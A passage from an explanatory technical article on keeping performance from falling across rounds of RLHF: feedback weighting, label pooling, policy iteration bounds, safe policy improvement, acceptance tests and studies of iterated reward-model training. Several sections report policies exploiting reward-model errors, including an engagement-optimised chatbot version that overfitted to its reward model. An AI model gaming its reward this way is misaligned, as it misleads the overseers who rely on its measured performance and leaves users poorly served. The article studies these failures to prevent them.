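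A different repair is to limit the weight of the feedback. Let w be the total share of the feedback rewards in the mixture, f their weighted average, and D the difference between the highest and lowest values of f. The agents' policy π̂ maximises the mixture, so

(1 − w)J_R(π̂) + wJ_f(π̂) ≥ (1 − w)J_R(π*) + wJ_f(π*)

The returns of two policies under f can't differ by more than D/(1 − γ). Rearranging gives

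J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ (w/(1 − w)) · D/(1 − γ)

In the two-action example, this limit is 1.04/(1 − γ), just above the actual loss of 1/(1 − γ). If w is 0.1 and people rate the robot's methods from 1 to 7, the loss is at most 0.67 points an evening. Stacking is a full point worse than the tray, so the robot uses the tray whatever the ratings are. (This is our derivation. It treats the agents as a single decision maker, and imperfect training adds up to ξ/(1 − w) to the loss.)

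M3HF does the opposite, because its decay rule moves weight from R to the feedback. With α = 0.9, the factor w/(1 − w) is 0.56 after the first round and 6.4 after the fifth. Exempting R from the decay would slow the shift, but R's share of the weight would still shrink as the pool grew, unless the algorithm also set a minimum for it.

A low feedback weight also limits how much good feedback can change the agents' behaviour. This matters less when R is sparse, because the agents then get little information from R at most steps, so even a small extra reward can guide them. Potential-based feedback avoids the trade-off because it leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight.

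### What the experiments tested

The chefs in *Overcooked* work in a kitchen of 7 × 7 squares, and each sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. They earn 200 points for a correct salad and 10 for chopping a vegetable. They lose 0.1 at every step and more for delivering the wrong thing (the paper gives both 5 and 50 as the penalty). A round consists of 5,000 episodes, and a person comments at most five times during training.

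M3HF trains the chefs with IPPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent learns its own policy. M3HF beat all the baselines, including IPPO without feedback, in all three kitchens and for both salad recipes. It also won more games of simulated five-a-side football than the baselines did.

Wang and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on the harder salad, in a kitchen whose layout forces the chefs to cooperate. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs:

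| Version of the method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments turned into rewards without parsing or weight adjustment | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Parsing by a language model, no weight adjustment | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Full method | 102.7 ± 10.8 |
| Feedback only once, at the start | 43.1 ± 10.3 |

Repeated feedback was much better here than a single comment at the start. The best policy came from watching what the chefs did wrong and correcting it, which a reward written in advance can't do. Another comparison on the same task gives M3HF a return of 164.8 after 400 training iterations, so the two sets of results presumably average over different periods. In that comparison, the best of three hand-written extra rewards reached 94.9 after 1,000 iterations.

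One experiment simulated poor feedback in every round. In Wang and colleagues' example, the message falsely claimed that the chefs had made two salads and that there was "nothing to improve". The chefs' final performance was slightly below that of IPPO without feedback. Wang and colleagues consider this evidence for their proposition because performance did not drop much.

But the test has little to do with zero-mean noise. Wang and colleagues report no attempt to make the errors average to zero, and their example contained no advice that could have misdirected the chefs. On this task, IPPO alone averaged only 19.2 after 400 iterations and 27.4 after 1,000, so it seldom delivered a salad, and bad feedback had little performance to reduce. Finishing below IPPO also means the feedback did some harm compared with training on R alone, even if the chefs still did better than at the start.

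Comments from the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro did not help much either. It was given the same kind of video, but its advice, such as to improve coordination, was too vague to turn into a reward easily.

To test the March proposition directly, experimenters would start with a team that already performs well, add random errors of known variance to the feedback rewards, and compare results with and without the weight rule. To test the June version, they would alternate good and harmful comments over many rounds.

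The best evidence for checking feedback against R is the difference between the second and third rows of the table. Adding the weight adjustment raised the average return by 34 points, which is large compared with the variation between runs, although there were only three runs. The people in these runs were trying to help, so the result suggests that the check makes ordinary feedback more useful, but it doesn't show how well the check protects against bad feedback. The check also requires a reward that a program can measure, such as the score in a game, and most language-model tasks have no such reward.

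## What keeps performance from falling from round to round?

Performance is less likely to fall if the agent learns from the labels of every round, not just the latest, provided that errors in different rounds are largely independent. Testing each new policy before adopting it is a stronger safeguard. Such tests can keep the chance of any fall over the whole run below a limit the developer chooses in advance, but they require a measurement of the original reward that doesn't share the feedback's errors.

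### Pooling labels across rounds

Recall the agent that chooses between an action worth 1 point and another worth 0, after a rater has scored each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. It picks the wrong action 24% of the time. Now suppose that the rater scores both actions again in every round. (The calculations for this example are ours.)

If the agent uses only the latest scores, its chance of a mistake stays at 24% in every round, so it takes the wrong action 4.8 times on average over 20 rounds. If it instead averages all the scores so far, the standard deviation of the difference after K rounds is √(2/K), and the probability of a mistake is Φ(−√(K/2)). That is 8% after 4 rounds and 0.2% after 16. The agent then takes the wrong action about 0.8 times in total on average, however long the process continues.

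Pooling therefore limits the expected total loss but doesn't rule out a loss in a given round. There is a 5% chance that the first round's scores favour the right action but adding the second round's scores reverses the ranking.

All this assumes that the errors are independent from round to round. Suppose that each error has variance σ² and that the errors on the same action in any two rounds have correlation c. The variance of the average of K errors contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

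(1/K²) · [ Kσ² + K(K − 1)cσ² ] = cσ² + (1 − c)σ²/K

Only the second term shrinks as the rounds continue. The first term behaves like fixed noise, so any number of rounds is worth at most 1/c independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, for example, an unlimited number of rounds is no better than four independent rounds:

| Rounds | Latest labels only | All labels, independent errors | All labels, correlation 0.25 |
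|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 24% | 8% | 14% |
| 16 | 24% | 0.2% | 10% |
| No limit | 24% | 0% | 8% |

Errors are likely to be correlated if the same people rate the same kinds of behaviour under the same instructions. Pooling also requires a score to mean the same thing in every round, which isn't the case if raters judge each action against the current policy.

### When each policy becomes the next reference

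A KL penalty can have the same effect as pooling, even if the developer discards the old labels. If each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by exp(d/β), where d is the difference between the two actions' scores in that round. After K rounds, the log odds have changed by the sum of all K differences, divided by β. If the two actions start with equal odds, the chance that the agent favours the wrong one is again 8% after 4 rounds and 0.2% after 16. If the reference never changed, only the latest difference would count, and the chance would stay at 24%.

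However, as the first section noted, errors that repeat also add up.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) raises this concern about direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model. It argues that a policy distorted by noisy preferences passes the distortion on when it becomes the next reference, and that such errors may grow over the rounds. In the two-action example, independent errors carry over, but their sum grows only like √K, while the total contribution of the true difference between the actions grows like K. Repeated errors are more dangerous because their sum also grows like K.

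### Do evaluation errors accumulate?

When actions have long-term effects, a developer may improve the policy through *policy iteration*. This method estimates the value of each state under the current policy, then switches to the actions that look best by those estimates. If the estimates are off by at most e in every state, the new policy's value in any state is at most 2γe/(1 − γ) below the old policy's. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives this bound, which comes from a textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis.

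A separate argument limits the shortfall over many rounds. Let a_k be the largest gap, in any state, between the best possible value and the value of the policy after round k. Then

a_{k+1} ≤ γ a_k + 2γe/(1 − γ)

The old gap shrinks by a factor of γ because the new policy has chosen its next action afresh, so the old policy's faults affect only the discounted future. The second term is the most that new evaluation errors can add. Repeating the inequality gives a long-run limit of

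2γe/(1 − γ)²

This is the standard bound from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's 1996 textbook. In 2003, Munos proved versions that use an average error instead of the largest one.

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, evaluation errors can lower the return by up to 1.8 points in a single round, but the long-run shortfall is at most 18 points. If the losses simply added up, they could reach 36 points after 20 rounds.

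The bound doesn't guarantee steady improvement, though. The policy may lose 1.8 points in one round, recover in the next, and repeat this forever. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), approximation errors can cause such oscillations even with unlimited data. The bound is also very sensitive to e. At e = 0.5, it allows a shortfall of 90 points, more than the household robot's entire return of 70.

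Part of the reason is that the bound covers the worst possible errors, including errors that change in every round. Suppose every reward is off by at most 0.1 and these errors never change. The resulting values can be off by as much as 1, and for value errors of that size the bound allows a shortfall of at least 180 points. But exact policy iteration on a fixed faulty reward ends at the best policy for that reward, which loses at most 2 points by the earlier limit based on the largest error.

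### Changing the policy in small steps

Kakade and Langford's own method, *conservative policy iteration*, avoids large losses by moving only part of the way towards the policy that looks best:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

Here π is the current policy, π′ is the proposed one, and α is between 0 and 1. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains why small changes help. Value estimates for one policy are useful for judging another only if the two policies lead to similar states, and similar policies usually do.

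The method requires the *policy advantage*, A. This is the average amount by which the actions of π′ are better than those of π, in the states that π visits. If A is positive and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then choosing

α = (1 − γ)A / (4R_max)

guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R_max). Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, so these gains are on the scale of a single evening's reward.

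For the household robot, we calculate that the steps with guaranteed improvement are tiny. Suppose the robot always stacks, worth 6 points, and the proposal is to use the tray, worth 7. With γ = 0.9, using the tray tonight and stacking afterwards gives an advantage of 0.1. Under the formula, the robot would then use the tray on one evening in 2,800, for a guaranteed gain of 0.0002 points an evening, compared with 1 point an evening from switching completely.

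Small steps also don't correct a wrong reward. If the robot calculates A from frozen ratings of 5 for the tray and 7 for stacking, the method moves it from the tray towards stacking.

In practice, the developer also has to estimate A. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) controls the error in value estimates by running more trials from the states the agent actually visits. The guarantee may not hold for neural networks and other approximations. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* reports that the method still has no version for function approximation that preserves its guarantee at each step.

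### Keeping the old policy where the data are weak

A robust method can guarantee no loss if it compares the new policy with the old one under each possible reward. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, developed this approach for uncertainty about how the world responds to actions. For uncertainty about the reward, the objective would be

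max over π of [ min over r in U of ( J_r(π) − J_r(π₀) ) ]

The starting policy π₀ scores zero here, so the best policy can't score less. If the original reward is in the uncertainty set U, the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

Suppose the robot already uses the tray and receives ratings of 5 for the tray, 7 for stacking and 3.5 for single trips, each with a margin of 4.8. Stacking is rated 2 points higher than the tray but could be 7.6 points worse, so the robot keeps using the tray. Under the robust objective from the earlier section, it would have switched to stacking.

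But the robot also passes up improvements that it can't confirm. If it starts by stacking, it needs about 90 independent ratings of each method before the margins are small enough to confirm a one-point advantage for the tray. Over several rounds, the margins must be wider so that they hold in every round at once.

Petrik and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is likely to exist, and they propose an approximate algorithm. By our derivation, if only the rewards are uncertain and each has its own margin, the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve efficiently.

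*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) uses a simpler rule. When there is too little data on an action in a given state, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose that over 1,000 evenings the robot used the tray 900 times, stacked 80 times and made single trips 20 times, and that an action needs at least 50 trials to count as well sampled. Single trips keep their probability of 2%, however good their 20 scores are. If the tray has a higher average score than stacking, its probability rises to 98%, and the robot's average reward rises from 6.86 to 6.94.

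A strict cutoff treats an action with 49 trials very differently from one with 50. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead limits how far the policy can change based on how uncertain each estimate is. This lets the policy take some risks on uncertain actions while keeping a high-probability guarantee.

### Testing a policy before adopting it

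The repair suggested for M3HF is to restore the old policy whenever performance under the original reward falls. Measurements of that performance are noisy, so the repair needs a statistical test. The developer compares the two policies and keeps the old one unless the new one is clearly better.

Suppose a developer plans 20 rounds and accepts a 5% risk of ever adopting a worse policy. Limiting the risk in each round to 0.25% (5%/20) is enough, because the chance that at least one test goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. A normal error exceeds 2.81 standard deviations with probability 0.25%.

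Let the return of an episode have a standard deviation of 1. If the developer runs n new episodes with each policy, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n). To adopt a policy only if its measured gain is above 0.1, the developer needs

2.81 · √(2/n) ≤ 0.1

so n must be about 1,580 episodes for each policy. (This is our calculation. It assumes that the averages are approximately normal, which is reasonable for this many episodes unless the returns have extreme values.)

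If a worse policy passes the test, the loss is probably small. A policy that is worse by 0.1 has about a one in 100 million chance of passing. But the test also rejects many real improvements. It accepts a true gain of 0.1 only half the time, and a gain of 0.15 about 92% of the time.

Several details change the number of episodes:

- If the developer tries ten versions of the policy in each round, there are 200 tests instead of 20, and each policy needs about 2,420 episodes.
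- If both policies face the same starting conditions and their returns have a correlation of 0.8, about 315 episodes are enough.
- If the developer relies only on the variance and not on the normal approximation, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality requires about 79,800 episodes.

With this test, there is at least a 95% chance that performance doesn't fall in any of the 20 rounds, whatever the quality of the feedback. This requires that the developer can measure R separately from the feedback under test. If the same reward model is used to train the policy and to score the test, any response it overrates counts as an improvement in both.

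New human ratings can replace R if their errors have zero mean and are independent of the errors in the training labels. In that case, the noise only means that the test needs more episodes. If each episode's rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the variance rises from 1 to 5, and each policy needs about 7,880 episodes. But more episodes don't help if the evaluators share the original raters' biases.

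Running a bad policy to test it may do damage. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead tests the new policy on recordings of the old one. It weights each recorded return by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the same actions, calculates a lower confidence limit for the new policy's return, and keeps the old policy if that limit is too low.

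For example, if the untrained robot picks each method a third of the time and the new policy always uses the tray, evenings with the tray get a weight of 3 and the others get 0. The weighted reward is either 21 or 0, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 9.9. If the estimate is exactly 7, the lower 95% limit is about 5.4 after 100 evenings and 6.5 after 1,000. Only the second limit is above the untrained robot's average of 5.67. When one episode contains many decisions, their weights multiply. Ten tray choices in a row would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so the estimate would depend on a few very rare recordings.

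### Repeated training of language models

Developers of language models usually can't measure the original reward, but they can collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives two theoretical reasons why this may help. More relevant comparisons can improve the reward model's fit, and collecting them near the current policy reduces the mismatch between the responses the reward model was trained on and those it scores.

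Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. In each round, it labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A much smaller reward model (70 million parameters in the main experiments) then learned from the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against the small model for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so it did little to stop the policy from exploiting the small model's errors. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

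In every version, performance was better after the fourth round than after the first, although most of the gains came in the first three rounds. After a single round, scores from the large reward model became negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, scores after four rounds stayed positive even at high divergences. In all versions, the policy still exploited the reward model's errors to some extent.

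Training the reward model on all the labels so far worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest labels gave lower scores, and an equally large sample from all rounds did only slightly better than that. By the last round, the full pool contained four times as many labels as either. These results suggest that most of its advantage came from having more data rather than from mixing rounds. Wolf and colleagues didn't vary the amount of random error in the labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from averaging out noise.

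Averaging the scores or parameters of the small reward models from different rounds brought little or no benefit over using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or using the lowest score came close to the results of pooling all the labels.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the last policy, a policy that had exploited the reward model's errors in the second round stayed at or below an average score of zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final parameters improved scores steadily, but the worst runs did not recover. Continuing from the last policy pools independent errors in the two-action example, but in this experiment it also preserved the damage from exploiting the reward model.

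### When retraining reinforces the errors

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can make errors worse. The policy produces the data for the next reward model, so a policy that exploits an error also changes what the next model learns. Standard training ignores this influence. They derive a correction for it, which in its simplified form is

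−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the true value of the response, and ‖∇r‖ measures how strongly the score depends on the model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward for responses the model overrates and raises it for those it underrates.

In a simulation with a known true reward, the standard method first approached the best action and then moved away from it, while the corrected method reached it. The reward model learned from a store of only 50 examples, five of them new in each iteration, so it forgot everything older than about ten iterations. Wolf and colleagues got better results with all the data, which may partly explain why the two studies reach different conclusions. Gauthier and colleagues also found that failure was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, a problem that more labels can't correct.

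The correction in the simulation used the true value U, which a developer wouldn't know. For language models, Gauthier and colleagues therefore also tested a version that estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions change between updates. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 iterations, with another language model supplying the preferences, and a third model compared responses to 817 questions. Excluding ties, it chose the response from the version with the estimated correction over the standard method's response 54.6% of the time. The version with access to the true preferences was chosen over the standard method 63.2% of the time.

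The first result is weak evidence (p = 0.03), and the test accounts only for chance differences between questions, not between training runs. The comparison also shows that the corrected models did better than the standard one, but not whether standard training made the model worse than it was at the start.

### Tests with real users

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model for its social chat apps. After the public launch, they tested each of eight new versions for seven days on randomly chosen users, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one. Seven of the eight increased both the number of users who engaged with the chatbot and how much those users engaged.

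Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from users, the reward model had scored its responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with the usual 50–65%. But engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged barely changed. On conversations from internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%, which could have served as a warning.

Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a danger sign and aim for 60%, and the next three versions improved engagement again. One failure is little evidence for an exact threshold, but it shows the value of measuring outcomes without relying on the reward model. Engagement is an imperfect measure, though, because a chatbot can hold people's attention without serving them well.

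### Keeping every trial policy acceptable

A test before adoption doesn't protect the people who encounter the policy during the test. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim to make every policy that the algorithm runs satisfy a set of safety requirements, including the slightly altered policies it tries out in order to learn. Their method maximises helpfulness plus a *log barrier*:

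J_help(π) + η · Σᵢ log(mᵢ(π))

Here mᵢ is the margin by which the policy meets the i-th requirement, and η sets the strength of the barrier. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy away from the boundary.

Several people judge whether each response is acceptable, and the algorithm estimates these margins from the share of positive answers, minus an allowance for error. It then limits each update so that no margin can lose more than half of its value. To choose the direction of the update, it uses people's comparisons of responses from the current policy with responses from slightly altered policies. Both responses in a comparison use the same random seed, so they differ less by chance.

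Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy in T updates meets all the requirements, where δ is the risk allowed in each update. This bound adds up the risks of the updates, as the acceptance test does. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe and that the probability of each answer depends on the true quality of the response in a known way. Raters may therefore make random mistakes, but the guarantee would not hold if they shared a bias.

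They tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, but trained only eight adjustable numbers and used simulated raters. None of the policies had a negative estimated margin, while an earlier method violated the requirement in 43.5% of its updates. The tradeoff was slower progress, with helpfulness rising from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the earlier method. By our count, each run of 300 updates used about 157 million simulated judgements, far more than anyone could collect from people.

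The guarantee covers only the safety requirements, so helpfulness can still fall from one update to the next. In principle, a developer could add a requirement that performance under the original reward stay above a threshold set just below the starting policy's performance. If the theorem's other assumptions still held, no policy would fall below that threshold during training, except with the small probability Tδ. But the raters would have to judge, without any shared bias, whether each response met the threshold.
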